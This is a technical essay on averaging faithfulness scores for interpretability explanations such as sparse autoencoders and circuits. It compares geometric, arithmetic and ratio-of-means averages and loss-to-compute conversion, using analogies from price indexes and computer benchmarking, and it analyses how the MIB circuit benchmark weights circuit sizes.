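Suppose two methods have these scores on two items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Mean of ratios | Geometric mean, explained | Geometric mean, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.895 | **0.044** |
| Method Y | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.900** | 0.100 |

X and Y tie on the mean of ratios. Y is slightly ahead on the geometric mean of the explained shares, but X is far ahead on the geometric mean of the unexplained shares, with less than half of Y's error.

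The geometric mean averages logarithms, which magnify differences between numbers close to zero. X is 0.09 better than Y on item 1 and 0.09 worse on item 2. In logarithms of the explained share, these differences become 0.095 and 0.105, so X's shortfall on item 2 counts slightly more. In logarithms of the unexplained share, X's advantage on item 1 (0.01 against 0.10) becomes 2.30, while its shortfall on item 2 (0.19 against 0.10) becomes only 0.64.

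A geometric mean of explained shares gives the most influence to failures, because their shares are close to zero, while a geometric mean of unexplained shares gives the most influence to items that are explained almost perfectly. If a method's explained share is 1 on one item and 0 on another, both geometric means are zero, which indicates complete failure when averaging explained shares but a perfect explanation when averaging unexplained shares.

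A researcher could combine the two versions by dividing the geometric mean of the explained shares by the geometric mean of the unexplained shares. The result is the geometric mean of the odds, f/(1 − f), which converts back to a share of 0.954 for X and 0.900 for Y. This average meets the complement requirement, but it is very sensitive to failures and near-perfect items.

The complement requirement also conflicts with the theorem that supported the geometric mean. With two or more items, none of the weighted geometric means that the theorem allows meets this requirement, so no average can satisfy it together with the five basic axioms and circularity.

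### Which ratio carries over

The choice of share also matters when a researcher describes an improvement as a ratio. An SAE that goes from explaining 98% to 99% explains about 1% more than before, but it leaves half as much unexplained. If the same improvement carried over to a model where the SAE explains 60%, explaining 1% more would bring it to 60.6%, while halving the unexplained share would bring it to 80%.

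Doctors have the same difficulty with treatments. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, notes that major clinical guidelines tell doctors to multiply a patient's baseline risk by the treatment's relative risk. If a treatment lowers the risk of death from 2% to 1%, the relative risk is 0.5, so the predicted risk for a patient with a 40% baseline risk is 20%. Multiplying that patient's 60% chance of survival by the ratio of survival rates, 0.99/0.98, gives a predicted risk of death of 39.4%.

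Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, addressed this problem in 1958. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) shows that the ratio Sheps preferred stays constant across groups of patients under certain biological conditions. The choice of ratio therefore depends on how the treatment works, not just on algebra.

Interpretability researchers have no comparable theory of which ratio should stay constant between models. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that the ratio of unexplained gaps varies, because treating the dominant direction separately reduced the added loss by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.6% in Pythia-70M.

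### The case for the unexplained share

When scores are close to 1, the explained share makes large differences look small. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a loss recovered of 0.976 for an SAE with about 2,000 active entries per token and 0.919 for one with about 400. The first score is only 6% higher, but the second SAE leaves more than three times as much unexplained.

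Averaging the explained share can hide improvements in the same way. Suppose zero ablation raised the loss by 10 nats in each of the nine models that Delisle and Tan tested. Their improved method would then raise the average explained share only from 98.7% to 98.9%, but it would lower the geometric mean of the unexplained shares by 11%.

*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, an online post, recommends plotting the unexplained share of the loss against sparsity. An improvement can then be stated as a factor, such as 2.7 for gated SAEs over standard ones in the data the post uses. A commenter preferred to plot the logarithm of the added loss. The post's author found this odd because a loss is already a kind of logarithm, but the commenter replied that researchers who study how loss falls with training compute do it routinely. Gao and colleagues provide some support for this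 scale. They found that, at a fixed sparsity, added loss followed a power law in squared error, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Another advantage of the geometric mean of unexplained shares is that its ranking of SAEs does not depend on the ablation baseline. The unexplained gap is the loss with the SAE minus the intact model's loss, so changing the baseline alters only the full gaps, which are the same for every SAE. In the earlier example, switching from zero to mean ablation changed the ranking by the geometric mean of explained shares, but the unexplained version favors Y with both baselines. The drawback is that its ranking can change with the reference model, unlike that of the explained version.

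The unexplained version's main weakness is that it gives too much weight to tiny improvements on nearly perfect items. If X's score on item 1 rose from 0.99 to 0.999, its geometric mean of unexplained shares would fall from 0.044 to 0.014, although X would have recovered less than one percentage point more on that item. Differences this small may be noise. On a single token, a flawed reconstruction may even lower the loss by luck, which makes the unexplained share negative and the geometric mean unusable. It is safer to report the unexplained share but average it with the mean of ratios or the ratio of means. The ranking is then the same as for explained shares, and readers can still see when one method's error is half of another's.

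### Why 90% can be a poor score

The unexplained share makes differences easier to see, but it treats every nat of loss as equally important. Suppose a model's loss is 2, its loss with an SAE in place is 3, and its loss after ablation is 13. The SAE recovers 10 of the 11 nats, or 91%, but the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean over tokens) falls from 13.5% to 5%.

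Reducing a language model's loss by one nat is much harder when the loss is already low. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study of removing capabilities from language models, points out that reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than reducing it from 3 to 2. Early in training, a model learns which words are common, which greatly reduces the loss. An explanation can recover most of the gap by preserving such basic knowledge while losing much of what distinguishes a strong model from a weak one.

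In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated how high a score an explanation needs. One side estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below about 98% would reduce the model to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This rough estimate used a baseline predictor based only on how often words or pairs of words occur. On this view, an explanation of a large model needs to score around 99%, or it may cover only abilities that weaker models already had.

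The dialogue also considers scoring an explanation by the share of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 that it recovers. This would lower the scores, but only by rescaling them. With a weaker model's loss of 4 as the baseline, the SAE in the example would score 50% instead of 91%. A drop in loss from 4 to 3 would still count as much as a drop from 3 to 2.

### Converting loss into training compute

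Some researchers prefer to measure how much training compute it would take to reach the loss the model has with the explanation in place. On this measure, the GPT-4 SAE from Gao and colleagues scores only 10%, although its loss recovered is 98.2%. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, listed the tenfold reduction in compute among the work's limitations.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scored their results against the target model's own training history instead of against other models. They split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into thousands of simple pieces and estimated how important each piece was at each token. They then ran the model with various pieces weakened or removed and measured its loss. The score was the share of training compute the original model had used when it first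 reached that loss, so a score of 27% means it got there after 27% of its training compute.

| How they ran the model | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
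| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The baseline for loss recovered in this table is 10.83, the loss from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens. The loss recovered scores differ by less than 4 percentage points, while the compute recovered ranges from 100% to 8%.

The conversion preserves the ranking of two explanations of the same model on the same text, because a lower loss always corresponds to more compute. But the ranking can change when researchers convert the loss separately for each dataset or model and then average the results.

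Compute ratios are also more like prices than fidelity scores are. Both amounts of compute are positive, and no one has to choose a zero point. If explanations of two models recover 10% and 0.1% of the original compute, the geometric mean is 1%, a typical 100-fold reduction. The ordinary average is about 5%, which mostly reflects the better result. The geometric mean is therefore easier to defend here, provided the researcher averages the compute recovered rather than the compute lost.

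### Replies on cost and difficulty

The main practical objection, which the developers of gated SAEs raised, is that measuring how loss falls with compute takes substantial resources. *Beyond Data Filtering* shows that the resources needed can be modest for small models. It describes training four models with 34 million to 254 million parameters and fitting a separate curve relating loss to compute for each of three kinds of text, because a single conversion from loss to compute would not suit all three. For a large commercial model, outside researchers usually have neither the training history nor a matching family of smaller models.

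Bushnaq and colleagues used earlier checkpoints of the same model for comparison, which avoids training other models but tends to give a higher percentage than a comparison with separately trained models would. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint saved halfway through is likely to be worse than a model whose complete training run used half as much compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8% to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4, noting that their figures cover the whole model instead of one layer. They also warn that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

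Fitting a curve introduces further uncertainty. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which studies training on repeated text, uses the common form

L(C) = E + K × C^(−γ),

where C is compute, E is the loss that remains however much compute is available, and K and γ describe how the rest of the loss falls. If L is the intact model's loss and L′ is its loss with the explanation in place, the share of compute recovered is

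((L − E)/(L′ − E))^(1/γ).

Because γ is small, modest changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute. In that study, a 2% to 4% increase in loss was equivalent to losing 19% to 33% of the compute. The study estimated three unknowns from six models, which is barely enough.

The results can be unstable, as in *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a change to how language models represent word order. The curve fits its five standard models about equally well for any E between 0.3 and 1.0. For the largest size, an E of 0.3 implies that the new method was worth 0.98 times the compute, and an E of 1.0 implies 1.12 times. The 0.98 figure is impossible because the new method had the lower loss, so it must be worth more than 1 times the compute.

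That problem is much less serious for large losses of compute. Two of the standard models in *LeRoPE*, with 608 million and 217 million parameters, had average losses of 2.63 and 2.90. An SAE that raised the larger model's loss to that of the smaller one would recover between 10% and 11% of its compute whether E is 0.3 or 1.0. With an ablation gap of 10 nats, the same SAE would score 97% for loss recovered. The conversion is reliable enough to reveal a large loss of compute despite a high score, at least within the range of models used to fit the curve, but too imprecise to distinguish two SAEs with nearly equal losses.

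A more basic objection is that matching a stronger model's total loss may be the wrong goal. In the dialogue, the other side doubted that explanations need to reach 99%, and expected that score to be very hard to reach because models probably contain many small, overlapping heuristics. Much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 may come from a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. An average over ordinary text, in either nats or compute, would be weak evidence of whether an explanation covers those places.

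One proposal in the dialogue is to choose tasks on which a large model is far better than a small one, then add an explanation derived from the large model to the small one. If the small model then closed 80% of the performance gap, the explanation must have captured something the small model lacked. The result would still be a normalized score, but zero would correspond to the performance of a working model instead of a broken one.

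## What the average is meant to estimate

Several averages pass most of the economists' tests, and economists disagree about which tests to apply. A researcher can choose more directly by deciding what the average should estimate, which statisticians call the target, or estimand. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which compares optimization software, weights each group of test problems equally. It adds that weighting each problem or each run equally could be right for a different population, and that researchers must state their weighting rule before interpreting a ranking.

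### Three targets

Suppose the items are a sample from a larger population, such as all the text a model will process, and let E[ ] denote the average over that population. Each formula then has its own target:

| Target | Definition | Average that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total behaviour recovered | E[a] / E[d] | Ratio of means |
| Score on a typical item | E[f] | Mean of ratios |
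| Typical multiplicative factor | exp(E[log f]) | Geometric mean |

The share of total behaviour measures overall effect, such as how much of the damage from ablation a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would undo on ordinary text. It is also an expected score, but for a randomly chosen unit of behaviour instead of a randomly chosen item. Levell treats prices the same way, with a population of pounds spent instead of products, so a product that takes five times as much of the budget counts five times as much.

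The score on a typical item suits claims about how a model handles each prompt, which is how Miller and colleagues think a circuit should be interpreted. "Typical" here means the expected score of a prompt drawn at random, which may be unlike most prompts' scores. In the earlier example, the scores were 0.8, 0.8 and 3.0, but the mean of ratios was 1.53. For a researcher who wants the score of a middle-ranking prompt, the median, 0.8 in this example, is the better choice.

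The geometric mean estimates a typical factor, which suits comparisons where a doubling and a halving should cancel. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, divides each model's error by a baseline model's error and takes the geometric mean over tasks. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares the speed of software patches from different sources, and prefers the geometric mean because no source is the natural reference. Cancelling suits a fidelity score less well, because overshooting on one prompt does not make up for falling short on another.

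The choice of target can change which method ranks first. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 AI coding agents could speed up 32 scientific programs. Its main score is the share of the original running time saved, averaged over the programs. This share has the same form as a fidelity score, with the original time as the full gap and the time saved as the recovered part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on this score with 67.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 59.4%, but Opus was slightly ahead on the geometric mean of the speedups, at 3.94 times against 3.83.

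Going from 10 to 100 times as fast raises the share of time saved only from 90% to 99%, but it multiplies the speedup by ten, so the geometric mean gives more credit for very large speedups. Both measures treat three Opus runs stopped by the provider's safety system as failures, with no time saved and no change in speed. Neither measure estimates the total time an agent would save over all 32 programs, because both weight short and long programs equally.

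### The statistical approach

Economists who follow the statistical approach treat the observed prices as a random sample and ask how close each formula usually comes to its target. A formula's estimates may be off on average, which is statistical bias, or they may vary a lot from sample to sample. The mean squared error combines the two, since it equals the squared bias plus the variance.

If the target is the average price relative in the population, the Carli index is unbiased, because the expected value of a sample average is the population average. The Jevons index is biased downwards unless all the price relatives are equal. It averages the logarithms of the price relatives and converts the result back into a ratio, and by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is never above the logarithm of the average. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because the Jevons index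 converges on the population's geometric mean.

The usual statistical argument for the Jevons index assumes that the logarithms of price relatives scatter evenly around a common trend. Levell thinks this describes prices more realistically than the alternative, but points out that it is irrelevant to what the index should estimate. Nematallah (2026) makes a similar distinction for computer benchmarks in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, saying that the distribution of the data should guide the choice of mean when an engineer repeats one measurement to reduce error. When the engineer wants to rank machines, the choice should depend on the property that matters, such as total running time. Even if running times are log-normal, the machine with the lowest geometric mean may take the longest in total.

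A biased formula can still be closer to the target in small samples. Suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common and have the gaps from the earlier example, so the scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 3.0 and the target is their mean, 1.53. With samples of two to five prompts, the geometric mean has a lower mean squared error than the mean of ratios because it varies less. With six prompts the errors are almost equal, and with seven or more the mean of ratios has the lower error.

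Levell ran a test of this kind on real prices, using 518 alcohol prices and 2,319 bread prices for each month from British households that scanned their grocery purchases between January and October 2010. For sample sizes from 20 to 200, Levell drew 30,000 random samples and compared the Carli and Jevons indexes with the average price relative weighted by spending. The Jevons index always had the lower variance. Both indexes were biased estimates of the weighted average, and their biases barely changed as the samples grew.

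Jevons had the lower error for alcohol in every month. For bread, Jevons did better at all sample sizes in February, May and July, as Carli did in June. The choice of base month also affected the results. An earlier study of alcohol prices from 2003 to 2011 had mostly favored Carli, so Levell warned against general rules. The guarantee that the mean of ratios has the lower error in large samples therefore depends on the target giving every item equal weight.

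### The small bias in a ratio of means

The ratio of means is also slightly biased for its own target, R = E[a]/E[d], because the sample's average gap appears in the denominator. The error in a sample is

ratio of means − R = [mean(a) − R × mean(d)] / mean(d).

The numerator is zero on average, but it may be related to the denominator. Replacing 1/mean(d) with a straight-line approximation and taking the expected value gives

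bias ≈ [R × var(d) − cov(a, d)] / [n × mean(d)²],

where the variance, covariance and mean on the right belong to the population. The bias is zero if the expected score is the same for prompts with large and small gaps.

For the three kinds of prompt, R is 0.861, var(d) is 2.59, cov(a, d) is 1.75 and mean(d)² is 5.76, so the bias is about 0.083/n. With 100 prompts, the bias is 0.08 percentage points and the random error is typically around 1.3 percentage points, so a researcher can ignore the bias.

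In very small samples, the formula understates the bias. For samples of two prompts, it predicts 0.04, but the true bias is 0.24. One in nine of these samples is the prompt with the tiny gap drawn twice, which scores 3.0.

### Putting an interval on each average

A 95% interval comes from a procedure that should capture the target in 95% of samples. For the mean of ratios, the textbook version is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is SD(f)/√n. The other two averages are curved functions of sample averages. The delta method handles this by replacing the curve with its tangent, which gives these standard errors:

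ratio of means: SD(a − R × d) / [√n × mean(d)]

logarithm of the geometric mean: SD(log f) / √n

For the geometric mean, the researcher computes the interval in logarithms and then converts its two ends back. With 100 prompts of the three kinds above, typical results would be:

| | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.89 |
| Geometric mean | 1.24 | 1.10 to 1.40 |
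| Mean of ratios | 1.53 | 1.33 to 1.74 |

Each average's interval excludes the other two averages. Each interval describes uncertainty about its own target only, and collecting more prompts would make the three results more clearly different.

When the average full gap is close to zero compared with its standard error, the delta method becomes unreliable for the ratio of means, and Fieller's method is safer. Fieller's method keeps every value of R for which the sample average of a − R × d is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Suppose the average recovered gap is 0.5 and the average full gap is 1, each with a standard error of 0.3, and their errors are unrelated. The delta method gives an interval from −0.16 to 1.16, and Fieller's method gives one from −0.09 to 1.62. The second interval extends higher because the true full gap may well be smaller than 1, which would raise the score.

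If the average full gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's interval is unbounded. This is awkward to publish but accurate, because the data are consistent with a denominator of zero. It would have been a useful warning for the Qwen prompts whose faithfulness scores varied so much between resamples. Fieller's method still assumes that the averages of a and d are roughly normally distributed, so a few huge gaps can make the interval inaccurate.

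The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The researcher draws n items from the sample with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. This works for any average, including the median, but it can only reuse items already in the sample. Suppose a circuit scores 0.87 on 99% of prompts and 100 on the remaining 1%, where the model's logit difference is tiny. The true mean of ratios is 1.86. A sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the extreme ones, in which case every bootstrap result is 0.87 and the interval has zero width. If the sample includes exactly one, the interval runs from 0.87 to about 3.84. If the mean of ratios has no finite expected value, there is no finite true mean for any interval to contain.

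The simple forms of these methods all assume that the items are independent. Levell considers standard errors for elementary price indexes unreliable because price relatives are not independent and statisticians don't know how they are related. Prompts from one template share a sentence structure and often the same names, so a thousand prompts from ten templates may provide little more information than ten independent prompts. A researcher can allow for this by resampling whole templates, though ten templates are hardly enough for a good interval.

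An interval over items also leaves out other sources of variation. Liu and colleagues resampled tasks in pairs, so both agents in a comparison always faced the same tasks. Their interval for Opus's lead over the third-placed agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 0.1 to 18.2 percentage points, which only just excludes a tie. It does not account for differences between repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points for the two agents they ran again. Similarly, if a researcher trains only one SAE with each method, an interval over items leaves out the variation between training runs.

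### The cost of living and the weight of each item

Under the economic approach, a price index should estimate how the cost of living has changed. *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) gives the standard definition, which Konüs proposed in 1924. The index is the lowest cost of reaching a given standard of living at the new prices, divided by the lowest cost of reaching that standard at the old prices.

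The right average depends on how far people can switch to cheaper goods. Suppose a household spends £50 on each of two goods, and the price of one doubles. The same basket now costs £150, so the index is 1.5 if we assume no switching. This is the Carli index. If the household instead always divides its spending equally between the two goods, then under the usual model of such preferences it needs only £141 to be as well off as before. The index is then √2, or about 1.41, which is the Jevons index. Diewert acknowledges the objection that households may not minimize costs in exactly this way, but replies that they do buy less of a good when its price rises sharply.

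Both calculations used equal spending, which is rare. John Maynard Keynes and the American economist Correa Walsh objected to giving every good equal weight regardless of its economic importance. According to Levell, Diewert called equal weighting a "fatal flaw" at the higher stages of an index. Diewert quotes Walsh as wanting weights even for a single article, so that its average price reflects the quantities sold at each price.

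For fidelity scores, how often a kind of input occurs corresponds to the quantity of a good bought. Spending is price times quantity, so it corresponds to full gap times frequency. If a researcher samples prompts as they occur in use, the sample already reflects frequency, and the ratio of means then weights each kind of input by its full gap times its frequency. Levell describes the same relation for prices. The Dutot index matches the cost of a fixed basket if the chance of sampling a good is proportional to the quantity bought, and the Carli index matches it if the chance is proportional to spending.

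But spending is a better guide to importance than the full gap. A household chooses what to spend on each good, while a large gap shows only that ablation does a lot of damage. Researchers have to judge separately how much an error matters. Suppose 1% of prompts ask for dangerous help, and a circuit meant to explain a model's refusals scores 0.2 on those and 0.95 on the rest. If the full gap is the same for every prompt, the average weighted by frequency is 0.94. If the researcher decides that an error on a dangerous prompt matters 100 times as much, the average falls to 0.57. The same applies to weights for whole datasets.

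### Whether ignorance justifies equal weights

Diewert has argued that statisticians cannot apply the economic approach without data on quantities. Levell disagrees, relying on the old principle that someone with no reason to think one outcome more likely than another should give them equal probabilities. Budget shares resemble probabilities in that none is negative and they add up to 1, so Levell argues that a statistician who knows nothing about them should assume they are equal.

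The assumption of equal shares applies in both periods, so households must have switched towards the goods that became relatively cheaper, by exactly the amount that makes Jevons the right index. Levell proves that this result still holds when the statistician knows total spending in each period and requires consumers' choices to be consistent. If the statistician has reason to believe that people do not switch, equal shares in the base period lead to the Carli index. Levell suggests that this belief might be reasonable for medicines, or for goods sold in very different regions.

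The argument for Jevons does not carry over well to fidelity scores, because users do not switch away from the kinds of questions that a circuit explains poorly. Without switching, Levell's reasoning leads to the mean of ratios. A researcher could do a kind of switching by using an explanation only where it scores well, but that would raise the average above the mean of ratios, while the geometric mean is below it.

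The assumption of equal shares is also weaker here. It treats every item as an equal part of the total behaviour, although the researcher has measured the full gaps and knows that they differ. The shares could be equal only if each input's frequency were inversely proportional to its gap. Someone who knew nothing about the frequencies could as easily assume that they were equal, which gives the ratio of means. Levell has a reason to apply the principle to spending because households divide a budget, but there is no budget to divide among prompts. Records of real use would be a better basis for weights than either assumption.

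### Smith's objection to the geometric mean

In computer benchmarking, the strongest case against the geometric mean begins with a target. Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, regards the time a computer needs for a given amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance. An average of running times should therefore be proportional to the total time, and an average of speeds should be inversely proportional to it. In Smith's example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each, and the speeds are in millions of operations per second:

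| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1, seconds | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2, seconds | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total, seconds | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as Computer 3, but its arithmetic mean speed is ten times as high. The geometric mean is the same for Computers 1 and 2, although Computer 1 takes nine times as long as Computer 2. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times. When the programs are of equal size, it equals total operations divided by total time, so it is a ratio of means.

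Smith also reuses an example from *How not to lie with statistics*, which had recommended the geometric mean. Weighted by how much each program matters, the average running times are 28 units for processor X, 38 for Y and 32 for Z. The geometric mean ranks Y as the fastest, even though it is the slowest by this measure. Smith grants that the geometric mean gives consistent results whichever machine is the reference, but calls it "consistently wrong". The remedy is to add up the times before dividing by the reference machine's total. For fidelity scores, this means using the ratio of means.

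Others have made the same argument. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook, objects that geometric means do not predict running time and favors weighting programs by how often people use them. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) accepts weights proportional to running time because the aim is to reduce absolute time. In 2024, L. Eeckhout proposed replacing the geometric mean of speedups with a harmonic mean, in a paper whose title begins "R.I.P. geomean speedup".

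*GSO* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that optimize software, also uses the harmonic mean, because it penalizes slowdowns heavily. If one test runs at a tenth of its old speed and another runs 1,000 times as fast, the geometric mean is a tenfold speedup, while the harmonic mean is 0.2, a fivefold slowdown. If both tests originally took one second, their total time would rise from two seconds to about ten, which is also a fivefold slowdown.

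Nematallah replies that Smith and Eeckhout assume the programs run one after another, so their times add up to a total that a user cares about. Programs in a benchmark suite are usually independent samples of different kinds of work, and their running times are arbitrary. On one machine, a test based on the Perl programming language takes 503 seconds and a video-encoding test takes 113, but the Perl test is not 4.5 times as important. Nematallah therefore recommends the geometric mean when the same relative change matters equally in every program, and an arithmetic or harmonic mean when absolute changes matter.

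Totals can be a poor target even when it makes sense to add the quantities. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) takes the geometric mean of each language model's energy use on seven benchmarks, partly because the rankings then don't depend on how many questions each benchmark has. The choice hardly mattered here, since the rankings by total energy and by geometric mean had a correlation of at least 0.985.

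Smith's argument is persuasive for tokens in ordinary text, because their losses add up to the loss that researchers measure and train models to reduce. It is much less persuasive for tasks whose gaps depend on how someone designed the prompts, because the sum of those gaps has no meaning outside the test. But arbitrary gap sizes only justify weighting the tasks equally, which the mean of ratios also does. To use the geometric mean, researchers must also assume that raising a score from 0.01 to 0.02 matters as much as raising another from 0.5 to 1. That may be reasonable for running times, but few researchers would accept it for the share of a model's behaviour that a circuit explains.

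## Averaging in stages: datasets, models and leaderboards

A leaderboard score is usually an average of averages. A researcher averages over prompts to score a circuit on one dataset, then over datasets, models and sometimes circuit sizes. Each step has its own weights, and in one well-known benchmark the weights at the later steps affect which method ranks first.

### From loaves to inflation

Price statisticians also average in stages, from an elementary index for each narrow group of products up to an overall index weighted by household spending. According to *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual on the subject, the weight of a larger group is always the sum of the weights of its parts.

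The formula changes from one stage to the next. If the goods are identical, the office can divide total spending by total quantity in each period and compare the two average prices. For groups of similar goods, the IMF generally recommends the Jevons index, and it accepts the Dutot index only when the goods are nearly the same, such as several varieties of apple.

Fidelity scores have a similar ladder:

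| Stage | Prices | Fidelity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Sales of one identical product: total spending over total quantity | Tokens in one text: total recovered gap over total full gap |
| Middle | Similar products: an elementary index | Prompts for one task: one of the three averages |
| Highest | Different kinds of product: weights from spending | Datasets and models: weights the researcher chooses |

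The IMF advises statistical offices to form groups in which prices are likely to move together, because the formulas then give similar results. Researchers can do the same with prompts, for example by giving each sentence pattern its own group.

### Pooling everything or averaging the averages

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on two datasets:

| Dataset | Prompts | Full gap on each prompt | Score on each prompt |
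|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 900 | 1 | 0.5 |

Within each dataset, all three averages agree. Across both datasets, the mean of ratios is 0.54, because nine prompts in ten come from B. The ratio of means is (360 + 450)/(400 + 900) = 0.62. Averaging the two dataset scores instead gives 0.70.

A researcher who keeps the right weights can recover the first two results from the dataset scores. Weighting 0.9 and 0.5 by the numbers of prompts gives 0.54, and weighting them by the total full gaps, 400 and 1,300 − 400 = 900, gives 0.62. Equal weights give 0.70 and make each prompt in A count nine times as much as each prompt in B.

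Economists call an index consistent in aggregation if calculating it in stages gives the same result as calculating it all at once. For a ratio of means, it is enough to save Σa and Σd for each group. A mean of ratios requires the sum of the scores and the number of items, and a geometric mean requires the sum of the logarithms and the number of items. The median cannot be calculated this way, because the medians and sizes of two groups do not determine the median of the whole.

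Consistency is convenient but not always desirable. The IMF notes that a statistical office may know much more about spending at one level than at another, and that households may switch more readily between similar products than between different kinds. Most consumer price indexes therefore combine formulas that are not consistent with each other. A researcher may also have good reason to sum gaps within each dataset and then weight the datasets equally. The result is a score for an average dataset, not the share of behaviour recovered over all prompts.

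### A benchmark for finding circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) involves averaging at several of these stages. Mueller and colleagues built one part of it to compare methods for finding circuits. It uses four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI), the task of the disputed 87% circuit.
- Addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits.
- Multiple-choice questions about the color of an object, where the prompt contains the answer.
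- The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science questions divided into Easy and Challenge.

The main comparison covers four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It leaves out many task-model pairs, mostly because smaller models cannot do the harder tasks. Gemma and Qwen also split numbers into single digits, which rules them out for arithmetic. If addition and subtraction count as one task and the two ARC sets count separately, 11 pairs remain. Llama appears in five of them, Gemma in three, Qwen in two and GPT-2 in one.

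Most methods for finding circuits give every connection in the model an importance score, and the researcher must decide how many connections to keep. Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten circuit sizes so that this decision doesn't affect the comparison. The circuits keep at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. Everything outside the circuit takes the activations it would have on an altered prompt. They measure performance as the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and the altered prompt's answer.

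Let f(Cₖ) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections. The benchmark has two summaries:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A method scores well on CPR by finding components that help with the task, and on CMD by matching the model.

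### Large circuits get most of the weight

An area is an average over sizes, and its weights depend on how far apart the sizes are. Mueller and colleagues approximate the areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighboring points with straight lines. Each size then has a weight equal to half the distance between the sizes on either side of it:

| Share of connections kept | Weight in CPR and CMD |
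|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% together | 1.4% |
| 2% and 5% together | 6% |
| 10% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% |

The published results fit these weights. A circuit made of random connections should recover almost nothing until it includes the whole model, which would give a CMD of about 0.75. The random circuits in the benchmark have CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

These weights can favor the wrong method if the aim is to find small circuits. Suppose one method recovers nothing with up to 2% of the connections and matches the model perfectly at every larger size. Its CMD is 0.034. A second method scores 0.9 with 50% of the connections and matches the model perfectly at every other size, including the smallest, 0.1%. Its CMD is 0.040, so it ranks below the first.

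Mueller and colleagues wanted the summaries to reward small circuits as well as faithful ones. Integrating over the logarithm of k would serve that aim better, because it would give the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 10% to 100%. Their diagram of the two areas uses a logarithmic axis, on which those ranges are equally wide. With the current summaries, the faithfulness scores for small sizes are more useful than CMD to a reader who cares about small circuits.

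### Why CMD is not the distance of CPR from 1

Suppose a method's circuits score 0.5 at sizes with half the weight and 1.5 at the others. The average score is 1, so CPR is 1 and looks like a perfect match. CMD is 0.5, because every circuit is 0.5 away from the model. In general, the average of the absolute deviations is at least as large as the absolute value of the average deviation, so for the same circuits

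CMD ≥ |1 − CPR|.

Some published pairs of results seem to break this rule. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same method on IOI in Gemma, but with a CPR of 3.20, CMD would have to be at least 2.2. The two numbers describe different circuits, because the benchmark ranks connections differently for each measure. A reader therefore can't conclude from them that one circuit both matches the model closely and greatly exceeds its performance.

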